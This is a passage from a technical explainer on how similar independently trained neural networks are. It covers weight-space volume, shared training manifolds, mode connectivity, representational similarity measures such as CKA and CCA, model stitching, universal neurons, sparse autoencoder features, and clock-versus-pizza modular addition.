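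Such a number is almost no guide to how likely training is to produce the model, because training isn't a random draw. Comparing the volumes of two networks that fit the same data is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose did this for an image classifier with 3.4 million weights and found that the poisoned version ended up with the smaller volume. It had the larger volume for much of the training, until around step 30,000, when the loss on ordinary unseen images and the loss on the poison set also diverged strongly. One can treat a smaller volume as a longer description, because it takes more digits to specify where a small region is, so one would expect a network that had begun to memorise to have a smaller volume.

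These estimates could be badly wrong in absolute terms. The simplest version of the method usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few very long directions hold most of the volume and random samples miss them. Scherlis and Belrose correct for some of this but say they don't know how close they get. They also think training probably doesn't pick solutions strictly in proportion to their volume, and they defend only weaker versions of the idea. Their experiments include only one language model, Pythia 31M, and they had no poisoned version of it to compare. The evidence that volume steers training therefore still comes from small networks, mostly image classifiers.

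### Do different networks learn along the same path?

In *The training process of many deep networks explores the same low-dimensional manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024) analysed networks' predictions rather than their weights, which allowed them to compare networks with entirely different architectures. They trained 2,296 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, size, optimiser, seed and several other settings. They saved each network at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 sets of predictions.

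For each image, a network gives a probability to each of the ten categories. The team measured the distance between two networks' predictions P and Q as

d(P, Q) = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) × qₙ(c)),

where N is the number of images, and pₙ(c) and qₙ(c) are the probabilities that the two networks give to category c for image n. With a single image and two categories, two networks that both answer 0.9 and 0.1 have a distance of −log(0.9 + 0.1) = 0. If one of them answers 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the distance is −log(0.3 + 0.3), or about 0.51.

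Mao and colleagues then did something like drawing a map from a table of distances between cities. Each image gets ten probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves nine free numbers, so a network's predictions for 50,000 training images form a point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. The researchers looked for a map with far fewer dimensions that would preserve the distances. Their method lets some dimensions count negatively towards distance, as time does in relativity. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the table of distances, and 50 captured 98%. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, three dimensions captured nearly 84%. The "low-dimensional manifold" in the paper's title is this thin sheet of predictions, which nearly all the networks stay on as they learn.

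Architecture made the most difference to a network's path across the sheet, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Networks that differed only in their seed followed very similar paths. Larger residual networks, a common design for images, followed much the same path as smaller ones, but faster. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the same sheet when the team retrained them on the real labels.

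The 151,407 points come from every stage of training, and the map's main dimension separates them by how far they still have to go, so the 76% doesn't measure how alike finished networks are. All the networks also start out giving each category a roughly equal chance, and nearly all end up close to the correct training labels, because the objective rewards matching them.

The test images are more informative because the training objective doesn't determine the networks' predictions on them. Three dimensions captured 63% of the structure in those predictions, and the architectures differed more clearly. The median test error was 9.6% for large residual networks and 39.7% for fully connected ones, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. However, networks with the same architecture tended to get the same images wrong.

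Mingard and colleagues found many different functions, which is compatible with this result because they counted two functions as different if even one answer differed. Mao's distance averages over thousands of images.

Pratik Chaudhari, who led the project with James Sethna, gives two reasons for the result in Penn Engineering's *The Hidden Geometry of Learning* (2024). Photographs of real objects are a tiny subset of possible images, and people sort them into broad categories that a few features can distinguish. The paper adds that networks seem to learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last. Structure in the images can't be the whole explanation, because the team still found a thin sheet when they trained networks on artificial inputs that lacked the uneven structure of typical data. They think the common starting point is also responsible.

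### Can one average two trained networks?

The weights showed no such pattern. When Mao and colleagues compared networks with the same architecture but different seeds, each new seed added directions of variation. Some of that variation is superficial, since reordering a network's units changes its weights but not its function.

The small network from the start of this report shows how much the order of the units can matter when we average weights. Its units compute A = 2x and B = x − 3, with negative results replaced by zero, and its output is 3A − 5B. If we average its weights position by position with those of a copy that lists the two units in the opposite order, both units become 1.5x − 1.5 and both outgoing weights become −1. For an input of 4, the original and the copy each give 19, but their average gives −9. If we first reorder the copy's units to match the original, the average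 is the original network.

Researchers compare two separately trained networks by measuring the loss at points on the straight line between their weights, (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, as t goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the amount by which the loss rises along this line. If the barrier is low, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. According to the summary of the field in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), this typically fails for the raw weights but often holds after accounting for symmetries such as reordering neurons.

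Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that independently trained solutions all lie in one roughly bowl-shaped basin once their units are suitably reordered, according to *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026). Ainsworth and colleagues then developed Git Re-Basin, which pairs the units of two networks by comparing either their weights or their activations. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) credits it with connecting two independently trained residual networks on CIFAR-10. Independent training is important here, and *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that one early demonstration on ImageNet lacked it, because the two networks were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model.

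The evidence doesn't establish that the conjecture is true in general. If it were, much of the apparent variety among trained networks would be differences in the order of their units. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that earlier work had shown only a weak form of the conjecture, in which each pair of networks has a reordering that connects them. For all the networks to be in one basin, a single ordering of each network would have to work with all the others at once. The paper offers only initial evidence for this stronger form. It also finds that the reordering that aligns two finished networks aligns them at earlier stages of training.

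A low barrier also doesn't guarantee that two networks behave alike. Fan and colleagues note that test loss can vary across a region where training loss is low everywhere.

Connectivity is less dependable outside image recognition. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) cites work by Juneja and colleagues in which language models that were not linearly connected used different strategies to generalise. In such cases, the barrier between models may reflect a real difference in what they learned.

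A barrier between two networks may also mean only that the researchers allowed too few ways of matching them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found that reordering is too limited for transformers, which have other symmetries as well. When they allowed for more of these symmetries, they found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained image transformers, and between independently trained copies of the language model GPT-2.

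Researchers have since run this test on much larger models than the ones used to measure simplicity bias or volume. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that the barrier stays low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, more than 200 times the size of the model Scherlis and Belrose measured. The barrier is significantly higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size. So large size alone doesn't prevent two models from being connected, but a result for one family of models may not hold for another.

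## How is the similarity of two networks measured?

Researchers can compare two networks' weights only if the networks share an architecture. Most studies compare activations instead, because that requires only that both networks accept the same inputs.

Suppose a researcher shows the same n inputs to two networks and records the activations of one layer in each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every unit. A given row represents the same input in both tables, but the columns have no such correspondence, and X may have 500 columns while Y has 2,000. Researchers usually start by centring both tables, which means subtracting each column's average from its entries.

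A similarity measure has to ignore some differences between X and Y, or almost every pair of networks would count as different. Klabunde and colleagues list the changes that a measure might ignore. The mildest is reordering the units. If we treat each input as a point whose coordinates are its activations, a measure might also ignore rotating, reflecting or evenly enlarging the whole cloud of points. A much broader choice is to ignore every invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation replaces the units with weighted sums of themselves, from which we can still recover the originals. It can stretch the cloud a thousandfold in one direction and leave the other directions unchanged.

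Whether a change is harmless depends on how one uses the activations. Rotation usually makes no difference, but Klabunde and colleagues give the example of a set of word representations with an axis that runs from dark to bright, which rotation would disrupt. The order of the columns matters in the final outputs. If an image classifier answered "dog" for every cat and "cat" for every dog, a measure that ignores column order would score it as identical to a perfect classifier.

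### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method from 1936. It finds a weighted sum of the first network's units and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the n inputs. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs, until there are as many pairs as units in the smaller layer. The score is the average of these correlations, or of their squares. A score of 1 means that, on these inputs, every unit in the smaller layer is a weighted sum of units in the larger one.

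CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations. Raghu and colleagues defended this in 2017 because the next layer of the network could undo any such change. Braun and colleagues used the same freedom to produce their elephant.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that this freedom makes CCA useless when a layer has too many units. The small network with hidden units A and B illustrates why. For the inputs 1, 3 and 4, its activations are (2, 0), (6, 0) and (8, 1). After centring, each unit's three activations add up to zero, so the first two determine the third. The two weights in a weighted sum of A and B can be chosen to match the first two numbers in any centred list of three, and the third then matches automatically. CCA therefore gives this layer a perfect score with almost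 any other two-unit layer, even one filled with random numbers.

Kornblith and colleagues prove a general result about measures that ignore all invertible linear transformations. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and its activations are not redundant, every such measure gives the layer the same score, whatever those activations are. Adding inputs would solve the problem, but some image networks have layers with more units than the whole training set has examples.

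They also doubt that uneven stretching is harmless. Training tends to progress first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks trained from different seeds have similar directions of greatest variation. CCA gives these no more weight than directions in which the activations barely vary. Two variants are meant to correct this. SVCCA runs CCA on only the directions of greatest variation, keeping enough of them to explain a fixed share of the total (99%, for example). PWCCA gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of the original activations.

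### Comparing the arrangement of the inputs

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units altogether. It first measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, and then compares the two sets of similarities. Kornblith and colleagues mostly use the linear version:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of the table YᵀX comes from multiplying a column of Y by a column of X, input by input, and adding up the products. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ have a row and a column for every input and contain the similarities between pairs of inputs. CKA also equals the cosine of the angle between these two tables, treated as long lists of numbers. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high score means that pairs of inputs with similar activations in one network tend to have similar activations in the other.

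Reordering, rotation, reflection and uniform scaling don't change CKA, but uneven stretching does. The hundredfold rescaling of unit B leaves the small network's function unchanged, yet the CKA between the original and stretched layers is only about 0.60 on the inputs 1, 3 and 4. A low CKA score therefore doesn't prove that two networks do different things.

Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten copies of a ten-layer image network, trained from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and checked whether it was at the same depth. CKA matched the right layer 99.3% of the time. Guessing would be right roughly 10% of the time. CCA was right 1.4% of the time when the correlations were averaged and 10.6% when their squares were averaged. Its variants did little better, at 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA and 11.1%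 for PWCCA. In transformers, all the measures did better than guessing. The test is good evidence that CKA can identify corresponding layers, but it is little evidence of how alike those layers are, because the right layer only has to score higher than the wrong ones.

CKA's weakness is the opposite of CCA's. It weights each direction of variation by its variance in both networks, so a few large directions can decide the score. Suppose two layers have eleven units each, and that the activations have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other ten. The networks agree perfectly about where every input lies in the main direction, and not at all in the other ten. CKA is then

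(100 × 100) / (100² + 10 × 1²) ≈ 0.999,

while the average squared correlation from CCA is 1/11, or about 0.09.

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a popular method in neuroscience, the researcher calculates the distance between every pair of inputs in each system and then correlates the two lists of distances. A high score means that inputs far apart in one system are far apart in the other. Like CKA, RSA ignores rotation and uniform scaling. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, point out that RSA becomes equivalent to CKA after an extra centring step.

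Because these methods don't match up units, scientists can use them to compare a network with a brain. But scientists can record only a small fraction of a brain region's neurons, and Kang and colleagues show that this makes both CCA and CKA systematically too low. For CKA, they compared a layer of an image network with small random samples of its own activations, and the similarity score was quite low when few units were sampled.

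The orthogonal Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, then adds up the squared distances that remain between corresponding points. The result is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where the last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, a measure of how strongly the two clouds vary together. If researchers first scale both tables to a size of 1, the distance runs from 0, for clouds that match exactly after rotation, to 2. The two layers with eleven units have a distance of about 0.18, so Procrustes notices the disagreement that CKA all but misses.

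### Broad layout and close neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score ignores most distances and looks only at which inputs lie closest together. For each input i, the researcher finds its k nearest neighbours in each network, which form the sets S_X(i) and S_Y(i), and counts how many inputs are in both sets. The score is the average share:

m(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_X(i) ∩ S_Y(i)| / k

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use this score in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, typically with k = 10 and about 1,000 inputs, to argue that more capable networks converge on a shared representation of reality. They chose it because it may not matter exactly how similar a network makes two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The score stays the same as long as each input keeps the same k nearest neighbours, in any order. For example, moving a tight cluster of more than k inputs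 to the far side of the space doesn't affect the score, provided the cluster doesn't land near another one.

Two pairs of made-up networks show how much this score can differ from CKA. Each network has a single unit, so it represents an input as one number, and each pair receives the same six inputs.

In the first pair, the activations are 0, 1, 3, 100, 101, 103 in one network and 0, 3, 1, 100, 103, 101 in the other. Each network has only one unit, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists. After centring, the products add up to about 15,001 and the squares in each list to about 15,009, so CKA is (15,001/15,009)², or about 0.999. The nearest-neighbour score compares each input's single nearest neighbour in the two networks. In the first network, the nearest neighbours of inputs 1 to 6 are inputs 2, 1, 2, 5, 4 and 5. In the second, they are inputs 3, 3, 1, 6, 6 and 4. None of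 these match, so the score is 0.

The second pair has activations of 0, 1, 10, 11, 20, 21 and 10, 11, 0, 1, 20, 21. In both networks, the nearest neighbours of inputs 1 to 6 are inputs 2, 1, 4, 3, 6 and 5, so the nearest-neighbour score is 1. The products of the centred activations add up to 201.5, and the squares add up to 401.5 in each network, so CKA is (201.5/401.5)², or only about 0.25.

| Measure | First pair | Second pair |
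|---|---|---|
| CCA (average correlation) | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 0.999 | 0.25 |
| RSA | 0.999 | 0.37 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.001 | 0.996 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours (k = 1) | 0 | 1 |

The networks in the first pair put the same inputs into two distant groups but arrange each group differently. Those in the second pair group the inputs into the same three couples but put a different couple in the middle. Neither score is wrong. CKA measures whether two networks have the same broad layout, and the nearest-neighbour score measures whether the same inputs lie side by side, so showing one kind of similarity does not establish the other. A raw score is also hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance, which for the nearest-neighbour score here is one match in five.

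Real networks rarely produce such extreme disagreements. Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks using several measures, most of which ranked the pairs of networks in much the same order. But the choice of measure can still affect the conclusion. They first tried CKA and saw only a very weak trend towards convergence, even among networks trained on the same kind of data. They then built a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both networks. When they used it to compare image and language networks, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. This suggests that any convergence is mostly local. They also chose their main measure after seeing CKA give a weaker result.

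### Do the scores track what networks do?

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They wanted a stronger reason to trust a measure than that it seems sensible.

One study tested three similarity measures by deleting directions of variation one at a time from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with those along which activations varied least. To see how much information remained, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once the measured change exceeded the usual difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. CKA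 did not detect the change until 97% of the directions were gone, by which point the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (guessing would give 50%). Procrustes detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%.

PWCCA failed a different test. For two copies of BERT trained with different seeds, it scored the first copy's seventh layer as less similar to the second copy's seventh layer than to any other layer of the first copy. CKA could distinguish the second copy's seventh layer from the first copy's fourth or tenth layer.

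Ding and colleagues then tested the measures more systematically. They collected sets of networks, picked the best-performing one in each set as a reference, and checked whether networks with representations further from the reference also differed more from it in performance. The table gives the rank correlations between distance from the reference and difference in performance, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

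| What varied | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer (BERT) | Film-review probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and number of deleted directions (BERT) | Film-review probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed (BERT) | Sentences that catch out superficial reasoning | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
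| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds (BERT) | Number test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed (image network) | Corrupted pictures | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

PWCCA has no score in the last row because the layers had more units than there were inputs.

The measures track function well when the differences are large, as between an early layer and a late one. They hardly track it in the last three rows, where the networks differ only in their seeds and the test inputs are unlike the training data. Unfortunately, that is close to what we most want to know about separately trained networks. Ding and colleagues suggest that these networks may have varied too little in performance for any measure to detect. In the third row, where accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%, all three measures detected part of the difference even though they used only representations of ordinary inputs.

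The third row also complicates the layer-matching test. Kornblith and colleagues assumed that networks trained from different seeds should look alike, so they would count a measure's sensitivity to the seed as a fault. If seeds can change performance this much, some of that sensitivity is correct.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger comparison, put 24 measures through six tests on networks for text, images and graphs (data about linked items). No measure did best throughout. CKA came first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, a little-used relative of the mutual nearest-neighbour score, came first for images. It divides the number of neighbours the two networks share by the number of distinct neighbours in their two sets combined. If two networks share five of an input's ten neighbours, the nearest-neighbour score for that input is 0.5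 and the Jaccard similarity is 5/15, or 0.33. Procrustes was consistently in the top half, while RSA and SVCCA didn't stand out.

One of the six tests checks whether a measure can detect that two networks rely on different clues. The researchers planted a shortcut in the training data that revealed the correct label. It was always reliable for one group of networks, random for another and partly reliable for the rest. They then scored each measure on how well it rated networks in the same group as more similar than networks in different groups, with 1 meaning perfect separation. With one image network, CKA, RSA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all scored 1.00. With BERT, the best measures reached 0.64 and CKA only 0.38. A high CKA score between two language models is therefore weak evidence that they use the same clues.

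Another test correlates the scores with how much networks' individual predictions differ. For the same image network, the correlation was 0.36 for Jaccard similarity, 0.30 for CKA and 0.12 for RSA. These figures come from ten networks, which form only 45 pairs, so a correlation much below 0.3 could easily be due to chance. For one graph network, two versions of the Procrustes distance that differ only in how they prepare the activations gave correlations of 0.63 and −0.18. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which proposes new measures and tests them on the same benchmark, still describes the performance of such measures as very dependent on the task.

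### Joining two networks

Since scores based on geometry track function so loosely, some researchers test function directly, by model stitching. They connect the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) with a small new layer. They train only that layer and keep the weights of both networks fixed. If the combined network performs about as well as the receiver did on its own, they count the two networks as compatible at that point.

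Stitching ignores any difference that the connector can undo. The connector is usually linear, so it can rotate and stretch the sender's activations. A more powerful connector would succeed more often, but might do so by solving the task itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests checking for this by measuring how well the connector does when the sender is untrained. The paper also shows that a score in the same family as CKA can give an upper limit on the error after stitching. This doesn't imply that networks that can be stitched together have a high CKA.

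Stitching can also work in one direction and fail in the other. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* gives the example of two successive layers of one network. Stitching from the earlier layer to the later one is trivial, because the network's own weights already compute the later layer from the earlier one. The reverse will probably fail if the later layer has discarded information. The paper therefore recommends stitching both ways and reporting the worse result, as a share of the receiving network's own accuracy.

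The connector can be trained either to make the combined network give correct answers or to reproduce the receiver's own activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the first method can be too forgiving, because the connector can exploit quirks in how the receiver makes decisions. The second can be too strict, because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers would ignore.

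An early sign that stitching might be too easy came in 2022, when *Model Stitching* extended the method to layers of different shapes. It found unexpectedly high accuracy in small image networks, even when the connector joined a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks that they knew to be different. They used pictures of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a different colour for each digit, so a 0 could be recognised from either its shape or its red background. They trained one network on pictures in which only the shape predicted the label, and another on plain patches of colour with no digits. When they stitched the colour network to the shape network, the result was more accurate than the shape network alone. The two networks are therefore compatible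 by the usual criterion, even though one had learned to recognise shapes and the other colours.

The colour network might have passed on information about shape without using it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used plain patches of colour to train and test the connector as well, with a receiver that had learned only from grey digits. The receiver was 99.0% accurate on its own task, and the stitched network got 100% of the colours right.

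They also replaced the sender with ten random lists of activations, one for each class, and added noise to produce thousands of variations on each. When they fed these through a connector into a receiver trained on ImageNet photographs, accuracy was under 5% at the two earliest points, 96.6% at the third and 100% after that, compared with the receiver's normal 76.1%. In another experiment, they stitched a photograph network to one that recognises birdsong. At the last layer, the combination was 88.4% accurate, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on birdsong.

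Smith and colleagues think the connectors succeeded because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when they added enough noise to blur the clusters. A linear connector can generally send ten cluster centres in a space of hundreds of dimensions to any ten places the receiver requires. CCA has a similar problem when it compares layers with hundreds of units on only ten inputs. They confirmed that the pairing can be arbitrary by stitching a network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that a picture of a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This worked too, especially in the later layers.

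Stitching doesn't always work. Besides the failures in early layers, a network trained to rely on shape in photographs reached only 49.2% when stitched to the ordinary ImageNet network, well short of 76.1%. But a failure is hard to interpret, because training may have missed a good connector.

Researchers normally train the connector on the task that the receiver learned. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the noise and birdsong experiments departed from this procedure, which could make those tests unfair. But the first colour experiment followed it, and that experiment alone shows that successful stitching doesn't establish that two networks use the same information. Successful stitching does show that the sender separates the classes in a way a simple connector can use, which is a much weaker kind of similarity.

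*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to invariances, the changes to an input that make no difference to a network. A network that relies on colour responds in the same way to a red 0 and a red 7, but a network that relies on shape does not. Telling the two apart takes a picture such as a red 7, because accuracy on ordinary test pictures, in which every 0 is red, can't show which clue a network uses. Ordinary stitching ignores invariances, and the paper proposes a form of stitching that takes them into account.

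## Do networks trained on the same kind of data learn the same things?

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) made a more literal comparison than CKA, checking whether each unit in one network has a counterpart in another. The team trained four image networks on ImageNet with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and each classified just under 59% of new photographs correctly. For every pair of units in the same layer of two networks, the team measured how strongly their activations correlated across the photographs.

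Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but many had none. In the first layer, 17% of one network's units had no match in the other with a correlation above 0.5. The figure was 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

Li and colleagues suspected that two networks might divide the same work differently. One might use six units to represent faces and the other five, which would leave one unit without a partner even though both networks represent faces equally well. They therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty for using many of them. In the first layer, about five of the 96 units were enough for a fairly good prediction, and in the second layer, two or three were enough. Predictions for the deeper layers were poor even without the penalty, and the team couldn't tell whether those layers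 really differed or the predictor had trained badly.

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that networks are built from features, which are directions in activation space that represent properties of the input, and circuits, which are features connected by weights. They also proposed that the same features and circuits form in many different models, which is now known as the universality hypothesis. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues call these proposals speculative, but note that if they are right, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it whenever they study a new model, instead of starting again each time.

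### Neurons in language models

Gurnee and colleagues tested the hypothesis on individual neurons, or units, in five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds. They ran 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, through each copy. For each neuron in the first copy, they looked for the neuron in each of the other copies with the most strongly correlated activations.

A layer has thousands of neurons, so the best match for a neuron can have a fairly high correlation just by chance. To correct for this, the team also found the best match among random mixtures of each layer's neurons, and subtracted its correlation from that of the best real match. A neuron whose best real match correlates at 0.8 and whose best random mixture correlates at 0.2 has an excess correlation of 0.6. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four copies, was above 0.5, a threshold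 they admit is arbitrary.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium passed, or about 1.3%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but the Pythia-160M result counts against this, because that model is much closer in size to GPT2-small than to GPT2-medium.

These low figures don't show that the copies have different representations. If one copy's layer were an exact rotation of another's, CKA would be 1 even if few individual neurons matched. The baseline also makes the test stricter, because it removes any agreement that a random mixture of neurons would show equally well. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are the wrong unit for analyzing most of what a network does.

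The few universal neurons are usually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word or part of a word, and others to a token's position in the text, a comma just before the current token, or a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, GPT2-medium has a universal neuron that responds most strongly to that letter and less strongly to tokens that begin with it.

The copies also resemble one another in ways that matching neurons would not reveal. From about halfway through GPT2-medium, more and more neurons raise the probability of a related group of tokens, such as years. Near the end, neurons that *lower* the probability of such groups suddenly become much more common. This pattern is very consistent across the five seeds, and Gurnee and colleagues found much the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

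A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), follows five copies of GPT-2 through training. Universal neurons appear early, and over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Removing them significantly increases the model's loss. Some of that increase is expected, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

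One reason neurons match so badly may be that many of them respond to several unrelated things. A network may also represent more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Researchers try to recover these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation list *a* into a much longer list *z*, in which only a few entries are active, and its decoder tries to rebuild *a* from *z*. A typical training objective is

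‖a − D(z)‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|,

where D is the decoder. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in *z*, with λ setting the balance. In a newer version called TopK, the autoencoder simply keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. People can often give an entry of *z* a plain description, such as "percent symbols after a number".

If these entries were a model's true features, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one-to-one to maximize overall similarity, once using the encoders' weights and once using the decoders'. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times with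 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two autoencoders trained on one layer of Pythia 160M, each with about 33,000 features, had only 42% of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with about 8 billion weights, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

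Many of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest partner in the second autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words, often in languages other than English. Both autoencoders were trained on the same language model, so the first feature's absence from the second autoencoder can't mean that the model lacked it.

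For the same reason, differences between language models can't explain any of the disagreement between the autoencoders. If autoencoders trained on two different models shared 30% of their features, that would be no worse than the agreement Paulo and Belrose found within Llama 3 8B. Anyone comparing models this way should first check how well two autoencoders agree on a single model.

Autoencoders can also exaggerate similarity. Paulo and Belrose discuss a study that used them to match features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. The team that made the autoencoders later told Paulo and Belrose that all of them had started from the same seed, which probably explains some of the agreement.

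How many features autoencoders share depends heavily on their design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared, but they used smaller autoencoders of the older type, and Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that type. Overlap also increased with longer training and decreased as features were added. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between autoencoders to the training objective, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change improves).

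Some ambiguity would remain even with perfect training. Suppose two features always occur together, one adding (1, 0) to the activations and the other adding (0, 1). The data contain only their sum, (1, 1), which could equally be the sum of (2, −1) and (−1, 2). As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no method that learns only by reconstructing activations can reliably separate such features without further assumptions.

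Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but shouldn't be treated as giving a complete list of what the model uses. They don't settle whether such a list exists. If it did, one might expect better tools to give more similar results, so the lower agreement among larger autoencoders is some evidence against it. But this evidence is weak because the results depend so much on the autoencoder's design.

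### Two ways to add on a clock

On a small enough task, researchers can avoid these problems by working out a network's whole method. They often use modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and the count starts again after 12. For *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours.

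The networks usually learn to place the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. Neel Nanda's team had earlier found that a transformer then adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. The network must multiply the coordinates of its two inputs, which attention makes possible.

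They then trained a transformer with constant attention, which always gives both inputs equal weight. This network can't use attention to multiply, but it still learned the task, with a method they call the pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. For 10 and 3, this midpoint lies in the direction of 15°, at about 0.26 of the circle's radius from the centre. For 8 and 5, which also add up to 1 o'clock, it lies at 195° and about 0.71 of the radius. The two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, but all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one straight line through it. Each possible answer has its own line, and the areas closest to each line look like slices of pizza. Doubling either angle gives the answer, since twice 15° is 30° and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°.

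Both networks give each candidate answer c a score and choose the highest. For a single circle, with w as the angle between consecutive numbers' positions, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two inputs are directly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network uses several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

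Zhong and colleagues used the difference in scores to tell the algorithms apart. When they restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula explained 75%. They also measured how the scores changed when they nudged each input's position. In the pizza algorithm only the midpoint matters, so nudging either input should have the same effect. The two effects had a similarity of 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard transformer.

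Researchers had tried every input to confirm that the network doubles the angle, but they had not explained how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) attempts to explain this.

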